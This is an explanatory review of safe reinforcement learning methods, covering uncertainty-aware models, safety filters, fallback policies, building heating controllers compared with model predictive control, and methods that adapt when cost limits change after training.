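Suppose a robot moves towards a wall at 6 metres per second, and its data show only that the brakes slow it by between 3 and 6 metres per second every second. In the worst case it needs 6 metres to stop, so it brakes 6 metres from the wall. In the best case it needs only 3, so it is worth finding out whether it can brake later. Braking at 6 metres is safe and also gives it a measurement of the brakes, which might narrow the range to between 4.5 and 5.5. On the next run it can then wait until it is 4 metres away and still stop in time.

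The pessimism is essential. In *ActSafe*, As, Sukhija and colleagues (2025) tested their method on a pendulum and on CartPole, where a cart balances a pole. With a Gaussian process, the agent incurred no safety cost in ten episodes of exploration. A version that planned with only the average prediction broke the limits in both tasks. Vignola and colleagues found the same on these tasks. On a real remote-controlled race car, relying on average estimates led to higher costs during training. However, the full, pessimistic ActSafe agent finished with a lower reward than the unsafe versions.

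### A safety filter trained only in the model

Eisele and colleagues' method, Dyna-SAuR, applies the same idea to a safety filter. The filter learns entirely from imagined runs, so it can fail there as often as necessary. To keep it from exploiting the model's errors, Dyna-SAuR treats an uncertain prediction as a failure, like a fall or a collision.

Each round of training has three stages:

1. An ensemble of seven networks learns the dynamics from all the real data so far.
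2. The filter practises in this model. It earns 1 for every step that is both safe and certain, and loses 100 when it leaves that region, which ends the run. To prepare it for many policies, the proposed actions come partly from the current policy with added noise and partly from noise alone.
3. The task policy learns with the filter in place, using both imagined runs and 40,000 real steps. It also pays a penalty for every correction.

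The real steps then improve the model and enlarge the region where its predictions are certain, so the next filter can allow more actions. The filter and the policy start from scratch in each round.

The filter divides the possible actions into an allowed part and a forbidden part with a straight boundary. If the policy proposes a forbidden action, the agent takes the nearest allowed one. Training also favours boundaries that forbid as little as possible, since a filter that forbids almost everything would be safe but useless.

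With the discount factor of 0.99 that Eisele and colleagues used, a filter value of 90 implies an expected time of at least 298 steps before the run leaves the safe and certain region. This holds in the model if the value estimate is right, and carries over to the real environment only as far as the model is accurate there. Eisele and colleagues checked the accuracy of the first five models of one CartPole run, and every prediction they tested inside the certain region had an error below 0.01. The models were also accurate well beyond that region, so it was much smaller than it needed to be.

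They tested the method on two tasks with ten training runs each. In their version of CartPole, the cart must quickly reach a goal near the end of its track without dropping the pole or running off the track. Walker is a simulated two-legged robot with 17 state variables and six motors, which must keep its height and lean within limits. If it jumps too hard, it will exceed the height limit no matter what it does in the air.

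On CartPole, Dyna-SAuR failed at most once per run. On both tasks, it had at least a hundred times fewer failures than each of three other methods:

- PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, which is model-free.
- Infoprop-Dyna, which learns the same kind of uncertainty-aware model but has no safety mechanism.
- DH-RL, which learns a similar filter by interacting directly with the environment.

Infoprop-Dyna earned the most reward on both tasks but kept failing, so a model that estimates its own uncertainty isn't enough to keep an agent safe. Dyna-SAuR earned more than the remaining two methods on CartPole and about as much as PPO on Walker.

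The comparison with DH-RL is less conclusive about the value of a model, because the two methods also describe the cut differently. DH-RL can describe the same cut in many ways, and it can describe cuts that miss the possible actions altogether. When Eisele and colleagues used this description in Dyna-SAuR, Dyna-SAuR couldn't learn a reliable filter that also allowed high rewards, even with its model. Some of DH-RL's failures may therefore come from how it describes the cut rather than from its lack of a model.

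### Methods with a guarantee

Dyna-SAuR has no proof that it will be safe in the real environment, but ActSafe has a safety guarantee if the dynamics meet a precise smoothness condition, the noise is Gaussian, and the agent starts with at least one safe policy. Under these assumptions, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every training episode. ActSafe first ignores the task reward and explores only to reduce uncertainty, then pursues the task. After enough exploration, its policy is close to the best one it could have reached safely. The amount of exploration the theorem requires grows with at least the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies it by at least 64.

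*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, a method that avoids the separate exploration stage. SOOPER starts with a cautious policy and uses it as a fallback. Before each action, the agent adds up three amounts: the cost so far in the episode, the predicted cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy, and a penalty for the model's uncertainty about that prediction. If the total is below the limit, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the cautious policy chooses the action.

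For example, suppose the limit is 10, the cost so far is 4 and the predicted further cost is 3. With an uncertainty penalty of 2, the total is 9, so the agent may try the new action. With a penalty of 4, the total is 11, which exceeds the limit, so the agent uses the fallback. As data arrive, the penalty shrinks and the agent needs the fallback less often.

The agent trains the new policy in the model, where each run ends as soon as the fallback would take over. The agent then receives, as reward, a low estimate of what the cautious policy would have earned from that point. This gives it an incentive to avoid the fallback whenever it can safely do better. Wendl and colleagues prove the same kind of safety guarantee as for ActSafe, and also that the average reward lost per episode shrinks towards zero, so the agent performs well during training and not only at the end.

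| | ActSafe | SOOPER | Dyna-SAuR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proven safety during training | Expected cost within the limit in every episode, with high probability | The same | None |
| Starting knowledge | At least one safe policy | A cautious policy that is safe in every plausible model | Recorded data: 30,000 steps for CartPole, 4 million for Walker |
| Results during training | No cost with a Gaussian process; some violations with camera images | Average cost within the limit in five simulated tasks and on a real race car | At most one failure per run on CartPole; at least 100 times fewer than the other methods on both tasks |

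The results in the table measure different things. ActSafe and SOOPER limit expected cost, so single episodes can still exceed the limit. Setting the limit to zero may not be possible, because Gaussian noise can occasionally push the system anywhere. Dyna-SAuR is designed for the stricter goal of no failures at any step, but the evidence that it comes close is only experimental. Wendl et al. and Vignola et al. both list guarantees for individual states as an open problem.

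The guarantees also don't carry over fully to neural networks. For its camera-based tests in Safety Gym, ActSafe replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of world models. This version still violated the limits, though much less than CPO and two model-based methods did. SOOPER's practical version also uses an ensemble. On the race car, it roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward over five training runs, while the measured cost stayed within the limit.

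### What safe training requires

Acquiring the starting knowledge can take a lot of data. For Walker, Eisele and colleagues needed 4 million recorded steps, as many as in 100 rounds of Dyna-SAuR's real practice. The filter has to judge large groups of actions at once, so the data must cover all combinations of the six motors, and the researchers made every second recorded action random to achieve this. They collected these data without safety constraints and counted only later failures in the comparison. ActSafe's camera-based tests likewise began with 200,000 steps in which violations didn't count. Where a real robot can't fail even once, its designers would have to obtain such data from a simulator or under close supervision.

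Some methods need much less data. Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*, started with 8,000 steps from a safe but weak controller, or under three minutes at 50 steps per second. Their filter allows an action only if each of five learned models predicts a way back to familiar states within a fixed number of steps. On four simulated tasks, including a drone with 12 state variables, the method had far fewer violations than most others, although the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues did about as well on the drone. Adding a rough physics model, with parameters 20% off, reduced violations about tenfold. Even an inaccurate model can therefore be a useful starting point if the agent learns to correct it.

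All of these methods depend on accurate uncertainty estimates, because their proofs assume that the true system lies within the range of plausible models. An ensemble's range can exclude the true system if all its networks make the same mistake, for instance because none of the training data came from icy roads. Their predictions then agree, and the agent treats a wrong prediction as certain.

Covering the range properly can take an enormous number of models. Vignola and colleagues draw random models from a Gaussian process and require a policy to be safe in all of them. Their theorem gives a number of models large enough that, with a chosen probability, at least one is close to the true system. For a probability of 95% and plausible values of the other constants, that number is about 66,000 for a system with two state variables, 1.5 billion for four, and more than 10³⁷ for Walker's 17. They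 report that far fewer are enough in practice, but the proof does not apply to those smaller numbers.

Using a learned model does not always make training slower. On Walker, a Dyna-SAuR run took about 24 hours on one GPU, while PPO with a multiplier took 26. On CartPole, Dyna-SAuR took eight hours and PPO took three. An agent that plans before every action may also fail to find an acceptable plan. In tests by Gronauer and colleagues, this usually happened in at most 2% of steps, but in the worst case, on a robot arm, it happened in about 39%. The agent then reuses the rest of its previous plan, which becomes less reliable the longer the planner keeps failing.

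Finally, the permitted region may stop growing too early. On Walker, Dyna-SAuR performed well from the start but hardly improved, and Eisele and colleagues name slow expansion in high-dimensional problems as a limitation. An agent may also never find some safe policies. If a robot knows one safe route and a better one lies beyond risky policies, it can't reach the better one through a series of small, safe changes. The optimality results of ActSafe and of Vignola and colleagues cover only policies that the agent can reach through such changes.

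### The same starting knowledge without a model

A model-free method can offer similar guarantees when the policy is simple enough. Safe Bayesian optimisation starts with policy settings that are known to be safe, estimates how cost varies with the settings, and tries new ones only if even the pessimistic end of the estimate is within the limit. It is model-free because it predicts the outcome of a whole policy rather than the next state. As and colleagues report that it has worked well on real systems, but only for policies with a few parameters, such as a standard industrial controller with three gains. By comparison, Dyna-SAuR's filter network for Walker has about 72,000 parameters.

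For larger policies, the published comparisons don't show whether a learned model is needed. Wendl and colleagues gave all their baselines the same cautious policy as SOOPER, but the baselines also appear to use the same learned model. The results therefore support SOOPER's fallback rule but don't show that a model is necessary. Eisele and colleagues gave PPO as many uncounted starting steps as Dyna-SAuR, but PPO can't reuse old data.

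In the closest test, Gronauer and colleagues compared their model-based filter with SQRL, a model-free method that uses a safety critic and replays old experience. SQRL had fewer violations than the other baselines in most cases, but more than the filter. It also started with different data, which deliberately included violations. A fairer experiment would train several safety critics on the same recordings as the model and treat disagreement among the critics as a sign of danger, as Dyna-SAuR does with disagreement among predictions.

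The critics might still be at a disadvantage if the recordings contained no failures. To learn that failure is unavoidable from a given state, a critic needs examples of what happens from there, or has to generalise from how the safety margin shrinks in milder situations. A dynamics model can learn from gentle braking how quickly the car slows down, then simulate crashes that have never happened. The filter can train on thousands of these simulated crashes before the real car moves.

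## Constraints that depend on forecasts or change after training

The braking table for the car gave a top speed for each distance, and it stayed correct as long as the brakes performed the same way. A table like this isn't enough when a limit depends on future weather or demand, because the agent's current state doesn't determine which actions are safe. It also fails if the owner changes the limit after training, because the stored rule still enforces the old one.

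### Heating a room before a cold spell

Suppose a room must not fall below 19 °C. In ordinary weather, full heating warms it by half a degree an hour. During a four-hour cold spell, the room loses half a degree an hour even with full heating. It will lose 2 degrees in all, so it must be at least 21 °C when the spell begins. If it is at 20 °C, full heating has to start at least two hours before the spell.

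| Hours until the cold spell | 4 or more | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest safe temperature | 19 °C | 19.5 °C | 20 °C | 20.5 °C | 21 °C |

The right action at a given temperature therefore depends on the forecast. At 20 °C with no cold spell coming, the controller can turn the heating off until the room is close to 19 °C. Two hours before a spell, it must heat at full power. One hour before, the room is already in a doomed state, although it is still a degree above the limit, because it can only reach 20.5 °C and will fall below 19 °C in the last hour of the spell.

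A thermostat set to 20 °C would let the room fall to 18 °C by the end of the cold spell. A controller whose only input is the temperature could prevent this by keeping the room at 21 °C all winter, but that wastes energy.

None of this requires the agent to learn a dynamics model. The weather forecast comes from an outside source. If the agent observes both the temperature and the hours until the spell, the table above is another stored rule, and a model-free method could learn it from experience.

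Real forecasts are harder to handle because they contain many numbers, and the agent has to train on enough combinations of them. If a six-hour spell is coming, a planner can calculate that the room must start at 22 °C. A policy trained only on spells of up to four hours has to generalise to the longer one. But the planner has to look far enough ahead. If the room is at 19 °C, full heating has to start six hours before the spell. If it starts slightly late, the temperature breaks the limit only near the end of the spell, almost twelve hours after the decision.

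Forecast errors affect both a trained policy and a planner. If the spell lasts five hours instead of four, a room that started at 21 °C ends at 18.5 °C. A policy trained on forecasts with realistic errors can learn to keep a margin, while a planner needs a margin from its designer or a description of how the forecasts tend to be wrong.

### Learned policies and planners in the same building

*Counter-Dyna* (2026) describes BOPTEST, an open-source set of detailed building simulations, as a standard test for heating controllers. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) uses BOPTEST's model of a house in Brussels with a heat pump and underfloor heating. The controller sets the heat pump's power every 15 minutes. The permitted temperature range is narrower when the family is at home.

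The model-free policies received forecasts of the outdoor temperature, sunshine and permitted temperature range for several times up to 12 hours ahead. The MPC planned 24 hours ahead. Both balanced energy use against discomfort, measured in degree-hours, where one degree outside the range for one hour counts as 1. A weight sets how much energy the controller will use to avoid discomfort. The table shows averages over three 14-day test periods. SAC is soft actor-critic, a model-free method from earlier sections.

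| Controller | Energy, kWh per m² | Discomfort, degree-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Standard controller without forecasts | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| MPC, weight 2 | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| SAC, weight 2 | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| MPC, weight 1,000 | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| SAC with a Lagrange multiplier | 2.81 | 7.5 |
| SAC, weight 100 | 3.10 | 3.8 |

The standard controller doesn't heat the house before the family comes home, and half of the discomfort under it occurred in the two hours after the permitted temperature range changed. SAC, whose inputs included forecasts, avoided most of this discomfort without learning to predict next states.

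Strict limits increased SAC's energy use more than the MPC's. With a weight of 100, SAC had slightly less discomfort than the strictest MPC but used 35% more energy. The multiplier version's target was zero discomfort, which was impossible because a period could begin outside the range and the house has no cooling, so the multiplier rose to its maximum of 100 in every training run. At a weight of 2, the methods differed by only about 2% in energy use, although the MPC had half the discomfort. Liebeskind and colleagues conclude that the choice of weight, and of a hard or soft limit, affected energy use more than the choice of algorithm.

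The MPC also had more information than the policies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of planning. It received the future heat output of the occupants and their appliances, and it estimated the temperatures of the walls and floor, which the policies couldn't observe. The forecasts were also exact. The MPC usually offered the better trade-off between energy and comfort in the two cold test periods, while SAC did in the mildest one.

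The policies also needed far more data than the MPC. Each policy was trained for 1.2 million steps of 15 minutes, or about 34 years of heating, which is possible only in a simulator. The researchers fitted the MPC's model to two weeks of data. The policy was faster at making decisions, taking 22 microseconds for each one compared with about four seconds for the MPC, but both are fast enough for a heat pump.

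Results from other studies differ on which method is better. Liebeskind and colleagues review one study in which DQN achieved an average of 62% of MPC's cost savings, and another in which SAC saved 7.1% of energy over a simulated year while three versions of MPC saved 7.2% to 8.4%. Ceusters, Cantú Rodríguez and colleagues (2021) found that reinforcement learning could outperform MPC after training in multi-energy systems, which combine sources such as electricity and heat. In their comparison, the forecasts had realistic errors and the MPC used a linear model. The planner's advantage depends on how good its model and forecasts are.

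### Combining MPC with learning

Earlier results were less favourable to model-free methods. *Reinforced model predictive control (RL-MPC) for building energy management* (Arroyo, Manna and colleagues, 2022) tested a value-based agent on the same BOPTEST house. The agent could not stay within the comfort limits, even though it had trained on the building model that the MPC used for planning.

They proposed a hybrid, RL-MPC, which plans a short way ahead with the model and uses a learned value function to estimate the value of what comes after, like the planners with a learned cost value in an earlier section. In the heating example, a three-hour plan made two hours before the cold spell would end before the room got too cold. A value function that accounts for the forecast could still assign a low value to the end of that plan because of the danger ahead. In tests without randomness, RL-MPC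 met the comfort limits and performed about as well as MPC.

In a follow-up paper, *Comparison of Optimal Control Techniques for Building Energy Management*, Arroyo, Spiessens and Helsen tried many settings of all three methods in six scenarios (two heating periods, each with three electricity tariffs). MPC still beat reinforcement learning, and the hybrid narrowed the gap. The paper suggests that earlier studies were more optimistic because they tested agents on very simple building models or let a backup controller enforce the comfort limits. The newer SAC results show that a model-free policy can come close to the limits in this house, so the agent's failure in 2022 wasn't inevitable.

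Field tests in occupied homes are rare. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) ran a model predictive controller and a reinforcement learner for a month each in the same house in Indiana. The reinforcement learner was a kind of hybrid that planned with a model whose parameters it learned from past data and kept adjusting.

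| | MPC | Model-based reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Energy saved (95% confidence interval) | 18.1% (4.4–30.9%) | 20.9% (2.6–38.3%) |
| Comfort | Acceptable | Three complaints |
| Estimated work to install in another house | 9 days | 6 days |

The difference in savings is far smaller than the uncertainty. The learner also kept the house cooler, which may explain some of its savings. One complaint came soon after installation, while the learner was still adapting, and two came midway through the month. The test shows that learning can reduce the engineering work that MPC requires, but it can't show how a model-free method would have performed.

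A safety layer can also use forecasts to adjust the constraint itself. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) describes one that tightens its limits when it predicts that conditions will change faster than the agent can safely adapt. In a simulated highway-merging task, this layer led to fewer violations than fixed constraints did.

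### When the limit changes

Suppose the owner of the room raises the minimum from 19 °C to 20 °C. After changing that one number, a planner can work out that the room must be at 22 °C when the cold spell begins, and that heating from 20 °C must start four hours before the spell instead of two. This works immediately only if the plan covers the whole spell, because a learned cost value for the later hours would still reflect the old minimum.

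A policy trained for 19 °C has no such number to change. Its designers can retrain it, or they can prepare for the change by training it on many limits and giving it the current one as an input. The policies in the Brussels house were trained this way, with the permitted range while the family was at home varying from half a degree to three degrees either side of 22.5 °C. The agents from the section on average limits, which have a cost budget in their state, are another example.

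It is harder to generalise from only a few limits. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collected data with cost limits of 20, 40 and 60, then tested limits from 10 to 70. Their model-free method, CCPO, writes each Q-value as a product of two learned parts:

Q(s, a | limit) = ψ(s, a) · z(limit)

The list ψ describes the state and action, and z weights each item on the list according to its importance under a given limit. The method can therefore estimate values for a limit it has never used. It then calculates which actions would earn the most reward within each of many limits, and trains a single policy to imitate them.

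The table shows how far the cost exceeded the limit, averaged over the limits not used in training. One alternative gives SAC the limit as an extra input. The other blends the actions of two policies trained for the nearest limits.

| Simulated task | CCPO | Limit as an extra input | Blend of two policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball moving in a circle | 0.8 | 6.3 | 5.6 |
| Car driving in a circle | 1.5 | 12.7 | 9.1 |
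| Drone flying in a circle | 0.5 | 15.0 | 7.2 |
| Drone flying between boundaries | 0.3 | 10.0 | 60.4 |
| Four-legged robot running between boundaries | 3.3 | 7.8 | 0.03 |

CCPO generalised well except with the four-legged robot, where blending was safer but earned about 8% less reward. Across the first four tasks and all the tested limits, training policies for six limits instead of three reduced blending's average excess only from 16.7 to 12.5, while CCPO's was 0.7 with three training limits. Yao and colleagues also prove that CCPO's excess shrinks as the number of training limits grows, if Q-values split into two parts and z varies smoothly with the limit.

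### Switching policies at strict limits

*Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2024) introduces CAPS, which uses only recorded data to train two policies, one to maximise reward and the other to minimise cost. At every step, CAPS chooses between the actions the two policies propose. Like SOOPER in the previous section, it adds the cost so far to the predicted cost of taking an action and then following the cost-minimising policy, but it has no penalty for uncertainty. It discards any action whose total is over the limit, then picks the remaining action with the higher predicted reward. If both actions are over the limit, it takes the one with the lower predicted cost.

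With a limit of 20, CAPS allows an action whose total is 17. If the owner lowers the limit to 15, CAPS rejects the same action without retraining or a dynamics model.

With accurate cost predictions, CAPS keeps the expected cost within the limit in a deterministic environment whenever some policy can do so. In a stochastic environment, randomness can raise the expected cost by as much as ε per step, where ε is the largest difference in lowest achievable cost between two states that could follow the same action. Over a 1,000-step episode, an ε of 0.01 could therefore add 10 to the expected cost.

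In practice, the predictions are least reliable for enforcing strict limits. On a benchmark of 38 tasks, CAPS was safe on 33 with limits of 40 or 80, depending on the task, but on only 18 with limits of 5 or 10. The benchmark's designers had intended looser limits than 5 or 10, but the same error in predicted cost still uses up a much larger share of a strict limit.

A learned planner has since done better at strict cost limits. *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model, which gradually refines random noise into a sequence of future states and actions. The model takes the cost limit as an input, and a separate reward predictor steers the sequence towards higher reward. With a limit of 10 on all 38 tasks, the method was safe on 36 and CAPS on 21, and the two earned about the same average reward.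 In another test, the limit rose from 1 to 3 to 10 within an episode, and the cost stayed below the current limit throughout.

Predicting whole sequences doesn't fully explain this. TREBI, an older diffusion planner, also predicts whole sequences but was safe on only 15 tasks. It used a cost predictor to steer the sequences, and Chen and colleagues found that the outputs of such predictors often correlated poorly with the true cost. When they used a cost predictor to steer their own method, it exceeded the limit on every task they tried.

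### Data for objectives that come later

A new limit may concern something the agent never tried to control. Suppose the owner of a delivery robot decides that it should avoid grass. If the robot has learned to predict how many future steps it will take on each surface, it can immediately calculate the new cost of its current policy. With 5 steps expected on grass and 20 on gravel, a cost of 2 per step on grass gives a total of 10. Researchers call such predictions successor features. They don't show what other policies could do. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) notes that states of no interest before a change can become important after it. The paper therefore also tests adjusting the multiplier with new experience and retraining the whole network.

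Reward-free exploration avoids this problem by having the agent gather data before its designer has chosen a reward. The algorithm in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) learns how to reach each state at each time step, then tries random actions there. The resulting dataset is enough to find near-optimal policies for any number of rewards chosen later.

To prepare for every possible reward, an agent with S states, A actions, episodes of H steps and a permitted error of ε needs at least on the order of H²S²A/ε² episodes. If there are only N possible rewards, fixed in advance, the number grows like SA log N, leaving out H and ε. For 1,000 states, preparing for every possible reward can therefore take hundreds of times as much data. S²A is also the number of entries in a full transition table, which is roughly what the agent has to learn.

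Miryoosefi and Jin (2021), in *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to limits that arrive later:

1. The agent explores without a reward and stores its data.
2. The designer specifies the quantities to control, such as energy and discomfort, and the limits on them.
3. The algorithm gives each quantity a weight and uses the stored data to find a good policy for the weighted sum.
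4. It runs this policy for one episode, measures each quantity, and adjusts the weights to push the totals towards the permitted range.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4, then returns a random mixture of the policies it found.

For d quantities, exploration takes on the order of min{d, S} × H⁴SA/ε² episodes, which is only H times as many as the best method that knows the limits from the start. With three quantities and 1,000 states, the first factor is 3 instead of 1,000. Designers who know which quantities might matter can therefore use much less data, even if they don't yet know the limits. The guarantee covers only expected totals.

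Problems too large for a table need some simplifying structure. *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Zhang, Zhou and Gu, 2021) lists both model-based and model-free algorithms for reward-free exploration, so a learned model isn't strictly necessary. However, the model-free algorithms require the later reward to be a linear function of features chosen in advance. The paper's own model-based algorithm instead assumes that the dynamics are a weighted combination of known parts, and it works for any later reward. The paper also cites a proof that the number of exploration episodes can grow exponentially with H if the only assumption is that the optimal Q-function is linear.

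An agent that explores before its owner sets any limits will visit hazardous states as readily as safe ones. On a real robot, this exploration would therefore need one of the safeguards from the previous section.
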